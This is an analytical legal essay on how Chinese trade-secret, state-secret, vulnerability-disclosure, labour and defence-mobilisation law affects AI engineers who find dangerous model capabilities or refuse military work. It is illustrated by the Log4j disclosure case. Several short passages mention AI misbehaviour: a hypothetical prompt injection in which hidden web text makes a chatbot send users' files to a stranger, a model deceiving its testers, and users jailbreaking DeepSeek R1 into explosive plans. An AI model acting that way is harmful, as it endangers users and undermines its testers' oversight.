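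An employee's duty of secrecy can come from the employment contract, a separate confidentiality agreement or the company's internal rules. It can also arise from good faith and business practice when no contract mentions it, and employers can require it to continue after the person leaves. Copying files to a personal email account or cloud drive without permission is a violation even if the employee shows them to no one. The market regulator can impose fines of 100,000 to 1 million yuan, or up to 5 million in serious cases, including those that endanger national or public interests. The employer can also discipline the employee or sue.

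Under Article 15, a person generally does not infringe a trade secret by lawfully disclosing it to a state body to expose illegal acts or protect national security or the public interest. This exception is the clearest legal protection for an engineer who wants to report a dangerous model to the authorities. It does not cover disclosures to journalists, independent researchers or foreign governments.

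The 2025 rules also forbid officials to classify trade secrets, which gives an engineer some basis for arguing that test results cannot be state secrets, but does not settle the question. Article 28 of the trade-secret rules provides that commercial information which is a state secret comes under the State Secrets Law, so the rules evidently allow for overlap between the two. The exception for reporting to state bodies is therefore an unsafe basis for disclosure.

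### The rare-earth case

In April 2024 the Ministry of State Security published a case about rare earths, metals used in electronics and weapons. CISTEC has translated the state television report on it. Cheng, the jailed rare-earth manager mentioned earlier, met Ye, who worked at the Shanghai branch of a foreign metals company. After a meeting about bids to buy rare earths for stockpiles, Ye asked who had won, and Cheng did not refuse to discuss it.

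A foreign colleague then directed Ye to offer money for more information. Cheng supplied the types, quantities and prices of rare earths that China was buying for its reserves, and was paid large sums several times. Cheng had access to secrets through work and, according to the ministry, knew that the information was secret. The secrecy authorities later certified that the information included seven state secrets at the middle level.

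In November 2023 a court in Nanchang sentenced Ye to 11 years in prison for buying state secrets and illegally supplying them abroad. Cheng received 11 and a half years. The court also confiscated 500,000 yuan from Ye and 900,000 from Cheng, and fined Cheng 100,000.

The case confirms that business information about quantities and prices can be a state secret, and that Article 111 can apply when the recipient is a commercial buyer. It is weak evidence about unmarked material because, although the certification came after the disclosure, the ministry says Cheng already knew the status of the information. Only the authorities' version of the case is public. Cheng's sentence also covers bribery, so it does not show the penalty for an unpaid disclosure.

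Another case in the same release is closer to the problem of later certification. Zhu, a former head of an agricultural company, sold parent rice seeds to a foreign spy agency under cover of joint seed production. The secrecy authorities certified the seeds as intelligence, and a court in Hefei sentenced Zhu to 18 months. Officials could presumably treat an unreleased model's weights the same way.

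A case in the release is also relevant to employees questioned about a leak. Fu, a Chinese employee of a foreign institution in China, refused to come for questioning and then stayed silent. Fu also told colleagues in a work group chat about being "taken away by the police". The state security organs detained Fu for 15 days under the Counter-Espionage Law for intentionally obstructing officers. The 2023 version of the law allows at most ten days, so they probably applied the earlier version. Even so, the case is a published example of officials treating persistent refusal as obstruction, at least when they want a person to answer questions.

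### An engineer finds a dangerous capability

Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company finds that an unreleased model gives reliable, detailed help with making a virus more contagious. The engineer wants someone to stop the release. The risk depends on who hears about it and on the status of the work:

| Who hears about it | Purely commercial model | Model under a classified contract | Unmarked results later certified as secret |
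| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manager | Very low risk | Safe if the manager may know the secret and the engineer uses approved channels | Low risk |
| Chinese regulator | Low risk if the report is lawful | Needs consent from the classifying body | Fairly low risk, but not zero |
| The public | Likely trade-secret violation | Leak of a state secret | Possible prosecution for a leak |
| Foreign institute | Possible commercial espionage or supply of intelligence | Serious crime under Article 111 | Possible crime under Article 111 |

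If the model is purely commercial, an engineer who tells a manager about the problem reveals nothing outside the company. If the manager ignores it, the engineer can report it to a regulator and rely on the exception in the trade-secret rules, since the model's help with a dangerous virus plainly concerns the public interest. The engineer should send only what the regulator needs and avoid copying files to a private account first.

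Reporting to the regulator could still limit the engineer's later choices. A state body with the power to classify might declare the finding a state secret. Once it notified the engineer, the engineer could no longer discuss the finding with outsiders, even if the regulator did nothing about the model.

Publishing the internal results would probably violate the company's trade secrets. If the company later released the model, the engineer would have more freedom to describe what any user could reproduce, because that information would no longer be hard for people in the field to obtain. Sending the internal results to a foreign institute is legally riskier than publishing them at home, since it could fall under the article on commercial espionage. An official might also call the results intelligence, because they concern a biological danger and are not public.

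Now suppose the company built the model for a military hospital under a classified contract. The test report probably adds detail to a classified matter and so has the same classification level. The engineer can tell a manager cleared for the project about it, but not a safety director who lacks that clearance. Even a message to the cleared manager could count as a leak if the engineer sends it on an ordinary chat app.

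Contacting the regulator is a much harder choice here than with the commercial model. Under the 2025 rules, people in an organisation outside the permitted group need the consent of the body that classified the matter to have access to it. An official at the Cyberspace Administration does not have access just because they work for the state. The engineer's safest external contact is the military client, which already knows about the project and can stop it.

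The secrecy administration also takes reports from citizens and protects those who make them, but it deals with breaches of secrecy, so a report about a dangerous model falls outside its task. If the engineer thinks officials should never have classified the results, only the employer, as an organisation, can use the formal objection procedure. Everyone must protect the results at the highest classification level in dispute until the authorities decide.

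The last case is the hardest to judge in advance. The company has no classified contract, and nobody has marked the results as secret. The engineer emails them to an institute in London, and six weeks later a provincial secrecy administration certifies them as secret. The engineer can argue that the results were not a state secret when they were sent, because nobody had classified them by legal procedure. The prosecution would reply that a specialist should have known that instructions for making a more dangerous virus concern national security. If the court accepted the engineer's argument, the prosecution could still ask it to treat the results as intelligence.

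The engineer would also have had no reliable way to find out beforehand whether the results were classified. The procedures for resolving doubts about classification are for state bodies and organisations that handle secrets, and they give an individual employee no right to a ruling. Asking the company's legal department in writing might help to show good faith, but if the department replies that the results may be sensitive, the exchange becomes evidence that the engineer knew they might be.

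## The Log4j case: reporting a software flaw abroad before telling the state

In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese company Alibaba, reported an extremely dangerous software flaw to an American foundation. Alibaba told China's industry ministry 19 days later, and the ministry suspended the company from a security partnership. The case concerns ordinary software, but it is one of the few public examples of an employee of a Chinese technology company sending urgent safety information abroad.

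### From the first email to the suspension

Log4j is free software that records what a program is doing. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of programs. The flaw let attackers run their own code on a computer by getting a particular piece of text into a program's log. US government analysts gave it a severity score of 10.0, the highest possible.

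Chen Zhaojun, of Alibaba Cloud's security team, reported the flaw to Apache by email on 24 November. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), a US government inquiry, found that Chen sent a description, a pointer to the faulty code, a working demonstration and screenshots. Chen warned in the email that the flaw "has a major impact", according to Bloomberg's *Inside the Race to Fix a Potentially Disastrous Software Flaw*.

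Apache's programmers were reviewing possible fixes by 29 November. They work in public, and on 6 December they posted a trial version of the corrected software. Three days later BoundaryX, a Chinese security company, described the flaw on the messaging service WeChat. The Board suspected that someone had worked out the flaw from the trial version but could not confirm it. Chen alerted Apache to the WeChat discussion, promised to keep the flaw secret until the official release and added, "Please hurry up." (Bloomberg dates this email to 8 December, the Board to 9 December.) Apache released its fix on 10 December.

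The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology first heard about the flaw from a third party on 9 December, according to ZDNet's *Chinese regulators suspend Alibaba Cloud over failure to report Log4j vulnerability*, which cites Reuters. The Chinese government told the Board that Alibaba telephoned the ministry on 13 December.

On 22 December Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud for six months as a partner in its platform for sharing information about cyber threats. The South China Morning Post's *Apache Log4j bug* notes that the ministry published no statement (Alibaba owns the newspaper). The Hindu relays a Chinese business newspaper's account of a ministry notice. *MIIT suspends Alibaba Cloud as cybersecurity partner* (Ma, 2021), in the state-run China Daily, gives the fullest version of the reasons, citing unnamed people close to the ministry. They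 said that the company had not reported the flaw in time and had not effectively supported the ministry's work on threats and vulnerabilities. After six months, the ministry would decide whether to restore the partnership, depending on what the company had corrected.

Alibaba Cloud replied that its engineer had followed industry practice by reporting the flaw to Apache, and that the company had not at first known how severe it was, according to Caixin's *Alibaba Cloud Says It Didn't Know Severity of Bug* (2021). The claim about severity is hard to reconcile with Chen's first email, although the security team may have understood the danger before its managers did.

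### The 2021 vulnerability rules

China's industry ministry, Cyberspace Administration and police ministry jointly issued rules on security flaws in network products in July 2021. The rules took effect on 1 September, less than three months before Chen wrote to Apache. *Cybersecurity 2026*, a guide for legal practitioners (Yin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), still lists them as part of the current framework.

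The duties depend on a person's or company's role. The table follows *Brief Review of Provisions on Administration of Security Vulnerabilities in Network Products* (Duan and Xie, 2021), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun.

| Who | Main duties | Duty to tell the ministry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies that provide software or hardware | Fix the flaw, notify the makers of any faulty component, and warn users who need to act | Yes, within two days |
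| Companies that run networks | Check and repair flaws in their own systems | No two-day duty |
| People and organisations that find, collect or publish flaws | Obey limits on publication and on telling foreigners | Only if they want to publish before there is a fix |
| Everyone else | Not exploit flaws or illegally collect, sell or publish them | None, but the rules encourage reports |

Researchers may not normally publish a flaw before the provider has dealt with it. If they think earlier publication is necessary, they must assess the matter with the provider and report to the industry and police ministries, which then decide. When researchers publish, they must include a remedy or precautions, and they may not exaggerate the danger or release tools built for attacks. During "major national events" they also need the police ministry's approval to publish. They may not give an undisclosed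 flaw to any overseas organisation or individual except the product's provider.

Foreign descriptions often make the two-day duty too broad. Schneier (2021), in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits*, wrote that anyone in China who finds a flaw must tell the government. (A "zero-day" is a flaw that the maker has not yet had time to fix.) The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) similarly applies the two-day deadline to any flaw discovered in China. Duan and Xie's narrower account is more convincing, because the rules encourage reports, which would be unnecessary if everyone already had to make them.

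The difference matters less in practice. *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023) points out that a researcher who wants to publish has to coordinate with the product's maker, which must then tell the ministry within two days. The main exception is probably a maker with no business in China, such as a foreign volunteer project.

### Did Chen or Alibaba break the rules?

Chen's report to Apache very probably did not break the rules. Apache maintains Log4j, so the exception for a product's provider applies, and Schneier noted months before the case that researchers could still inform foreign makers. A lawyer might question whether unpaid volunteers count as a "provider". But the industry ministry described Alibaba as reporting to "the relevant software providers" in a statement that the Chinese embassy in Washington passed to the Board in July 2022. The demonstration code is also hard to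 call an attack tool, since Chen sent it privately to the people who had to fix the flaw.

Alibaba's own position is weaker. The Cyber Safety Review Board reads the two-day duty as covering the company's products that contained Log4j, which would make Alibaba's telephone call 17 days late. Alibaba could have argued that the two days began only when it confirmed that its products had the flaw. Not knowing how severe the flaw was would have been a poor excuse, because the duty, as Duan and Xie describe it, applies to flaws of any severity.

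The rules do not require a company to tell the government before it tells the software's maker, although headlines about the case said that Alibaba had failed to tell the government first. If Alibaba's products contained Log4j, it had a duty to notify Apache as the maker of the faulty component. It could have met both this duty and its duty to report to the ministry by emailing Apache on 24 November and filing the report by 26 November. The reported reasons for the suspension were the delay and the lack of support for the ministry, not the contact with foreigners.

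In a later statement, the ministry called Alibaba's discovery and its report to the software's maker "worthy of recognition". The embassy official who read out the statement would not take further questions, and the ministry did not answer the Board's question about sanctions. The Board therefore could not verify why the ministry suspended the company.

### What happened to the company and the engineer

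The only known sanction was against the company. The rules punish product providers with correction orders, warnings and fines of up to 500,000 yuan, but do not list suspension from a partnership as a penalty. The South China Morning Post describes membership of the platform as official recognition of a company's skill at handling threats. By withdrawing that recognition, the ministry could embarrass Alibaba without publishing a finding that it had broken the law, and the company would have struggled to challenge the suspension in court.

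No published account reports that the authorities or Alibaba punished Chen, who did not immediately answer Bloomberg's questions. That is mildly reassuring, but a reprimand or lost bonus would probably never become public.

Apache's Log4j team thought Chen had acted properly. In The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process*, one member said that early reports allow faster fixes and that later ones increase the risk for all users. The Board also approved of Chen's conduct and feared that reports of a sanction would discourage other researchers. An employer could reasonably have its lawyers report the flaw to the ministry on the day an engineer contacts a foreign maker. A more cautious employer might require engineers to get permission before contacting anyone abroad, which would slow urgent reports.

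### Where reported flaws go

The ministry can legitimately use early reports to warn Chinese companies and protect government systems. But knowing about a flaw that has no fix is also useful to hackers. If Alibaba had met the deadline, officials would have known about Log4j two weeks before Apache's fix came out. The Board found no sign that Chinese state hackers or anyone else had attacked systems through the flaw before 9 December. It did find two days of activity in early December that looked like someone testing Chen's demonstration.

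Cary and Del Rosso traced where companies' reports of software flaws go. The rules require the industry ministry to share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, China's national cyber incident response centre. CNCERT/CC runs a database whose partners include the Beijing office of a Ministry of State Security bureau and a military contractor that investigators had connected to a hack of the American insurer Anthem. Information that a company files for defensive reasons can therefore reach organisations that carry out attacks.

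The Ministry of State Security has a separate database of software flaws. Cary and Del Rosso counted 151 security companies that report at least 1,955 flaws a year to it, including at least 141 critical ones. They conclude that the ministry almost certainly examines these for offensive use. The ministry's access to the flaws is better documented than its use of them, because outsiders can find lists of partner companies but can rarely trace an attack to a particular report.

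Other evidence points the same way but has gaps:

- In 2017 the security company Recorded Future found signs that the state security database delayed publishing critical flaws so that hackers could use them. This was four years before the mandatory rules.
- In 2022 Microsoft reported that hackers based in China were using more zero-days, and called the new rules a likely cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data does not make a trend.
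- USCC's *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states directly that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government.
- Leaked chats from i-Soon, a Chinese security contractor, mention a request to the police ministry for flaws found at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking contest. Insurance Journal (2025) quotes Winnona DeSombre Bernsen, a researcher at the Atlantic Council, who called the contest a "likely vulnerability feeder system". The chats concern contest entries, not companies' mandatory reports.

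The Cybersecurity Law appears to forbid this kind of use. Under Article 32 in CSET's translation, regulators may use information from cybersecurity protection work only to safeguard cybersecurity. But an agency could call hacking a foreign opponent a form of protection, and the engineer who found the flaw cannot check what happened to it.

Microsoft has since acted on these suspicions by restricting a programme that gives security companies early details of flaws in its products so that they can prepare defences. Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025) reports that in July 2025 Microsoft limited access for members in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government. It had been investigating whether a leak had led to a series of hacks that targeted as many as 400 organisations through SharePoint,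 its document-sharing software. Chinese companies no longer receive demonstration code, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*.

The reports do not establish that a Chinese member leaked anything. Duan and Xie also think a Chinese security company must report a flaw in a Microsoft product within two days only if its own product shares the flaw. Microsoft evidently did not want to rely on that distinction, and the limits apply to Chinese companies whether or not they have passed anything on.

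### How the rules apply to AI

The closest AI equivalent is a flaw in open-source software that many companies use to run their models. Suppose an engineer at a Chinese AI company finds a flaw that lets attackers take over any server running such a program, and the program's maintainers are in Europe. The engineer can tell the maintainers and should tell the company's security team the same day, since the company's own product probably contains the program and the company has two days to report the flaw. The engineer cannot lawfully warn a friend at a foreign AI laboratory before the flaw is public, because the friend's laboratory uses the program but does not provide it.

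The position changes if the flaw is in the company's own chatbot. For example, hidden text on a web page might make the chatbot send a user's private files to a stranger. This looks like an ordinary security vulnerability, but the provider is now the engineer's employer, so the exception that protected Chen does not cover any foreign recipient, including an AI safety institute. A foreign business that has built the chatbot into its own service is a downstream user, and the company must warn that business if the business needs to act. The duty belongs to the company, and an engineer who sent the warning without permission would be taking a considerable risk.

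Many AI safety concerns are not vulnerabilities in this sense. A model that deceives its testers, or gives detailed help with making a virus more contagious, may be working as its software allows, with no intruder involved. An official could still call a prompt that defeats the model's safeguards a vulnerability. If the rules do not apply, their exception for telling the maker does not apply either, and whether the engineer may report the concern depends on trade-secret, espionage and state secrets law.

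The engineer also has little power to keep a flaw from the state. The company must report it even if the engineer fears that hackers will get the information, so refusing to write the report would achieve little. Telling the software's maker quickly would help more, because the flaw is much less useful to attackers once users have installed a fix.

### Lawful channels in 2026

Article 20, the new AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law, commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and security supervision. It does not impose a specific duty on AI companies or create a channel for employees. An engineer can therefore cite it as evidence that the state takes AI risks seriously, but cannot rely on it to justify a disclosure.

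Article 24 is more useful because an engineer could cite it to press managers to report. It requires companies to act immediately on "security defects, vulnerabilities, or other risks" in their products, and to inform users and the authorities promptly as regulations require. "Other risks" could cover a dangerous model that has no conventional software flaw. A company that fails to comply faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan if it ignores a correction order or its failure causes harm, and up to 10 million yuan if the consequences for cybersecurity are exceptionally severe.

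Companies must also report incidents, and the Cyberspace Administration's national measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set deadlines for the more serious ones. Operators of critical information infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other private companies have four hours to inform the provincial cyberspace office. The measures cover cyberattacks, large data leaks and system failures. A worrying result from a pre-release test is not such an incident, because nothing has yet harmed a network or its data.

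An individual can go to the authorities without waiting for the company. Article 15 gives individuals the right to report in confidence acts that endanger cybersecurity to the cyberspace, telecommunications or police authorities. An office that receives a report outside its responsibilities must pass it to the right one. The authorities must also protect the person's lawful rights and interests.

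That protection is weak. Article 15 does not expressly forbid retaliation by an employer, nor does it expressly give a dismissed engineer a claim for compensation. Confidentiality also helps little if only four people knew about the problem, because the employer can guess who reported it.

The maximum fines for disclosing flaws through an unlawful channel have risen. When Duan and Xie wrote in 2021, an organisation that broke the disclosure limits faced a fine of up to 100,000 yuan, and responsible staff up to 50,000 yuan. Article 65 of the amended law raises these maximums to 1 million and 100,000 yuan if the case is serious or the offender refuses to correct the breach. If the disclosure has exceptionally severe consequences, such as disabling the main functions of critical infrastructure, the maximums are 10 million and 1 million yuan.

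### What Chinese laboratories publish

Chinese organisations publish AI safety results, including unflattering ones. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, released *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, which reports tests of Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed the laboratory's "red lines" for intolerable risk. But most were persuasive enough to cross its lower warning line for manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out that most had also crossed the warning line for biological and chemical risks.

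DeepSeek published safety tests with its September 2025 paper in Nature on its reasoning model, R1. The company rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly equal to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and better when combined with a separate filter for risky conversations. It also acknowledged that users could trick R1 into producing plans for making explosives, and that the model's reasoning ability made such plans more workable.

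These publications are strong evidence that Chinese law does not treat every finding about dangerous AI as secret. Biological weapons and deception are among the most sensitive topics in AI safety, and both organisations remain free to discuss their work with foreign scientists in print.

They are much weaker evidence about what an individual employee can do, because the institutions chose to publish and no one had to breach a confidentiality agreement. DeepSeek had already released R1 for anyone to download, so outsiders could repeat many of the tests. Outsiders cannot tell which results the two organisations held back. An engineer with worrying results on an unreleased model would do better to ask the employer for permission to publish, even in a shortened form, than to send the full results abroad alone.

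## Military AI contracts: who can refuse the work

In peacetime, a private AI company in China can probably turn down an ordinary military contract. Once it has signed one, its engineers are much less free to refuse the work, because refusal becomes a dispute with their employer and Chinese labour law gives them no right to object on grounds of conscience. In a national defence mobilisation, which turns civilian resources to military use, the state can demand help from companies and individuals.

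### Must a company accept a military order?

The National Defense Law is the basic statute on the armed forces and civilians' duties to them. China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defense* (2020) gives an English text of the current version, which took effect in January 2021. Article 7 requires companies, like all other organisations, to support national defence and complete defence tasks. The article on military orders is narrower than Article 7, which could cover almost any request from the army if read alone.

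Article 54 requires companies and individuals "undertaking national defense research and production or taking military procurement orders" to supply equipment and services that meet quality standards. The duty begins when a company takes an order, and the article does not require it to take one.

The previous version of the National Defence Law had a chapter on "Orders for Military Supplies", as the contents list in China Daily's *Law of the People's Republic of China on National Defence (2009 Amendment)* (2018) shows. Its Article 51 obliged enterprises to undertake defence research and production as the state required and to accept the state's military orders. The legislature dropped that wording in 2020. Article 38 of the new law instead calls for fair competition in military procurement. A company lawyer could reasonably argue that the legislature replaced compulsory orders with competitive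 procurement.

An official could answer by citing Article 7, or Article 56, under which citizens and organisations provide "convenience or other assistance" for military training and operations. That phrase most naturally describes help such as letting troops park on company land, but its wording does not exclude months of work on a targeting model.

The National Defense Law sets no penalties of its own. Article 380 of the Criminal Law punishes a company that refuses or deliberately delays a military order, but only in wartime and only in serious cases. The court fines the company and can imprison the responsible managers and staff for up to five years, or for longer if the consequences are serious. There seem to be no publicly known prosecutions of technology companies under this article. This is weak evidence that the state tolerates refusal, since China has not fought a major war since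 the offence entered the Criminal Law in 1997.

The National Defense Mobilization Law is harder to interpret. The legislature passed it in 2010 and adopted a thorough revision on 28 August 2026. The revision took effect on 1 October, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). Under Article 77 of the April 2026 draft, which NPC Observer hosts, officials would first order a company that refuses or deliberately delays "military procurement" to comply by a deadline. If the company missed the deadline, they could force it to perform and fine it. The Nepali news site Onlinekhabar reports that the adopted law also includes penalties and fines for refusal and deliberate delay.

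The draft does not expressly limit this penalty to a mobilisation. Elsewhere, the same chapter sets that limit with the words "after the state decides to implement national defence mobilisation". A local government could therefore argue that it may fine a company for refusing an army contract in peacetime.

The better argument is that a company can be penalised only for breaching a duty, and the law creates no general duty to accept military contracts. Its article on carrying out military procurement contracts applies after mobilisation begins, and to companies that have already taken on military tasks. The Criminal Law's wartime limit also suggests that Chinese legislators regard peacetime refusal as much less serious. Still, a cautious company might cite a shortage of staff or computing power rather than refuse on principle.

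The freedom to refuse military AI contracts is less useful in practice to some companies than to others. A state-owned company takes instructions from its owner, and a private company still needs the goodwill of its regulators. Military intelligence officers can also bypass procurement and ask for "necessary" assistance under the National Intelligence Law.

### Does the military compel companies or find willing ones?

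The best public evidence on how the military obtains AI is its purchasing records. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown's CSET, examined 2,857 AI-related contract award notices that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. (Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian companies and research into defence work.) The study found that 1,560 organisations had won at least one contract.

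State-owned defence groups and their research institutes were the leading suppliers among the 338 organisations that had won two or more contracts. But nearly three quarters of the 338 were "nontraditional vendors", companies from outside the old defence industry that reported no state ownership. About two thirds of these vendors were founded after 2010.

Companies normally have to compete for such contracts, so a company that wins several has evidently sought the work. The study therefore points mostly to willing suppliers. But it misses companies that quietly decide not to bid and secret contracts that the military places directly with a chosen supplier, because neither leaves an award notice. Pressure is most likely in those secret contracts, because the military may want a particular company's skills.

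In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters that DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The official also said that procurement records for the PLA and related bodies mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify those figures, and DeepSeek did not respond. That October, Reuters reported that it had found a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that referred to DeepSeek's models and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

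DeepSeek's models are open, so an army unit can hire a contractor to install one without asking the company. A tender that names DeepSeek therefore does not show that the company took part, and DeepSeek's models could end up in military systems even if it refused every military contract. An engineer who objects to such uses would thus achieve more by arguing against the release of a particular model than by declining to work with the army afterwards.

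In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba called the claims completely false. The newspaper could not verify them, and the evidence behind the memo is not public.

The Pentagon keeps a list of "Chinese military companies" and added several more in June 2026. Xinhua reported that China's commerce ministry responded by accusing the United States of stretching the concept of national security and suppressing Chinese companies without justification. The list is poor evidence that companies were forced to help, since a company can qualify through its ownership or its contribution to the defence industry, even if that contribution was voluntary.

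Chinese defence analysts worry that civilian companies are too hard to mobilise. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* describes research from the Beijing Institute of Technology which found that China's drone industry could meet only 60% of the country's wartime needs, although China has roughly 70% of the world's drone production capacity. Dong Fang Hong, a Beijing defence think tank, published an article warning that companies are only "potential resources" unless the state can identify, organise and lawfully allocate them quickly. These concerns suggest that the army cannot yet get whatever it wants from any company just by asking.

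Documented refusals are rare, and none rejected an order from the Chinese military. In 2022 Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, signed a public pledge with Boston Dynamics and four other companies not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Two years later Chinese state television showed soldiers exercising with a rifle-carrying robot dog that looked much like a Unitree product. The drone maker DJI suspended business in Russia and Ukraine in April 2022 so that neither side would use its drones in combat. Both companies stayed in business after taking these positions openly, but neither position required them to publicly turn down the Chinese military.

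No Chinese AI company or researcher is known to have rejected a PLA project and described what happened next. Such refusals could well occur without publicity. A manager who thinks a military contract is unprofitable or might lead to American sanctions can choose not to bid, and an engineer can ask to change teams.

An American company can also face serious consequences for refusing military terms, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different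 law, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

Anthropic could publish its conditions, sue the defence department and win part of its case. A Chinese company in the same position would struggle to do any of this. The contract terms might be secret, and a court could treat the dispute as a defence matter outside its jurisdiction.

### Can an employee refuse the assignment?

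Once a company has accepted a military contract, its engineers answer to their employer under the Labour Contract Law, in force since 2008, which has no clause letting workers refuse work on grounds of conscience. The closest provision is Article 32, under which workers do not breach their contracts by refusing dangerous work that a manager orders in violation of safety rules. It protects workers from hazards to themselves, such as an unsafe mine, and would be very hard to apply to an AI model that might endanger other people.

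Suppose a company wins a contract to adapt its image model to help an army unit spot vehicles in drone video, and an engineer assigned to the work refuses. The first thing to check is the engineer's employment contract, which has to describe the job. If it covers developing image models in general, it probably covers this assignment. Moving the engineer to a military base in another province would probably require the engineer's written agreement, because Article 35 requires both sides to agree to changes in the employment contract.

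The company can dismiss an employee without notice or severance pay for seriously breaching its rules, which normally prohibit refusing reasonable instructions. But the company has to prove that the breach was serious, and it must have discussed the rules with staff or their representatives and made them known. Politely refusing once and offering to work on something else is a weaker ground for dismissal than ignoring instructions for weeks.

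If an arbitrator or a court finds the dismissal unlawful, the engineer can ask for the job back or take twice the normal severance pay. Normal severance is one month's pay for each year of service, so an engineer with six years at the company would receive a year's pay after doubling. The law caps the monthly figure at three times the local average wage, and many AI engineers earn more than that. The company may therefore consider the cost of losing small.

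Secrecy makes the case harder to argue because the engineer might need project documents to show that the assignment went beyond the job description, and a classified contract would restrict access to them. An arbitrator would also have little legal basis for weighing the moral objection, so the engineer would do better to argue about the job description, the procedure or the severity of the punishment.

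For most employees, resigning is the safest way to avoid the work. Article 37 lets them leave on 30 days' written notice, or three days' notice during probation, without giving a reason or getting the employer's consent. If the employer uses violence, threats or unlawful confinement to make them work, Article 38 lets them leave immediately.

Engineers who resign may still face restrictions. Those who know trade secrets may have signed a non-compete agreement, which can last up to two years and requires the employer to pay monthly compensation. Staff in classified posts face much stricter rules under the State Secrets Law. They need approval to leave, for example, and face a restricted period afterwards. An engineer who may be unwilling to do military work is therefore better off raising the matter before signing a secrecy undertaking, while an ordinary resignation is still possible.

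The engineer has a better argument when objecting on safety grounds than when objecting to the army. Suppose the adapted model often mistakes ambulances for military trucks. Article 370 of the Criminal Law makes it a crime to supply the armed forces with weapons or equipment that the supplier knows to be substandard, and Article 54 of the National Defense Law requires military products to meet quality standards. Software may not always count as "equipment", but few managers would want to test that in court. A written warning from the engineer would also make it harder for them to claim that they did not know about the defect.

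The engineer can also use Article 57 of the National Defense Law, which gives citizens a right to make suggestions on national defence and to report acts that endanger defence interests. This right supports reporting a defective model to the military client, but it does not permit disclosure to a journalist or a foreign institute. Article 55 of the same law forbids divulging defence secrets. None of this helps an engineer who objects to the model because it is too good at identifying vehicles.

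### What changes in a mobilisation

Under the revised mobilisation law, the NPC Standing Committee decides on a general or partial mobilisation when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity, security or "development interests" come under threat. The president then issues the order. If the threat is direct and requires an immediate response, the State Council and the Central Military Commission can take the necessary measures before the Standing Committee decides, reporting to it as they do so. These rules are in Articles 13 and 14, as published in 人民日报's *《中华人民共和国国防动员法》自2026年10月1日起施行* (2026).

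The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks the new wording may let China use the law "below the threshold of war", Domino Theory reports. That is correct, but Article 8 of the 2010 text also required only a threat, not a war. The revision adds "development interests", a term the National Defense Law already used for mobilisation in 2020. A severe trade blockade or a cut in chip supplies might qualify under the new wording.

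Some duties begin in peacetime. The table lists the ones most relevant to AI companies and their staff. The first three rows follow the adopted law, and the last two follow the April draft.

| Duty | Who bears it | When |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Give accurate data to surveys of "mobilisation potential" | Anyone the state surveys | Peacetime and mobilisation |
| Stockpile technology, data and software, keep a specialist team and hold drills | Companies with assigned military research, production or repair tasks | Peacetime |
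| Put military needs first | Suppliers of technology, data or software to those companies | Mobilisation |
| Perform "national defence service" | Most adults, and companies in listed industries | Mobilisation, with training beforehand for the companies |
| Hand over facilities and equipment for military use | Any owner or user, with exemptions for homes and personal necessities | Mobilisation |

An ordinary AI company is most likely to meet the survey duty first. Xu Kui, a professor at China's National Defence University, told a military newspaper that the revision had added an explicit legal duty for those surveyed to supply data. In the same interview, Li Weihai, who heads the national security school at the China University of Political Science and Law, described the surveys as the basis for knowing what resources the state can mobilise. Officials could presumably ask how many processors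 a company owns and how many of its engineers can train a large model. If the company refused to answer, the draft would let them compel it to do so and fine it.

Samantha Hoffman, a specialist on Chinese mobilisation, makes the strongest case that AI companies already belong to this system. *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* concludes from the draft that AI developers are directly accountable to wartime planning and that the law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as a "mobilizable asset". The adopted law strengthens part of this argument, because its new Article 8 commits the state to using advanced technology in mobilisation and developing mobilisation forces in "emerging fields".

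Most of the detailed duties fall on companies with assigned military tasks and on their suppliers. A company that makes a homework chatbot and has no defence customers has only the survey duty and a general obligation to complete any preparations the law requires. Hoffman is right that preparation is continuous, but for such a company this may mean only filling in a form.

Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) says Article 7 lets the state collect any data closely related to mobilisation from any Chinese entity, and removes any meaningful legal barrier between civilian companies and the military's data requirements. The article itself provides for a data service system in which the state collects and uses such data "according to law" and protects their security. That wording suggests officials still need a specific power, such as the survey rules,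 to demand a particular dataset. Datenna sells a service for screening Chinese companies, so it benefits from an alarming interpretation.

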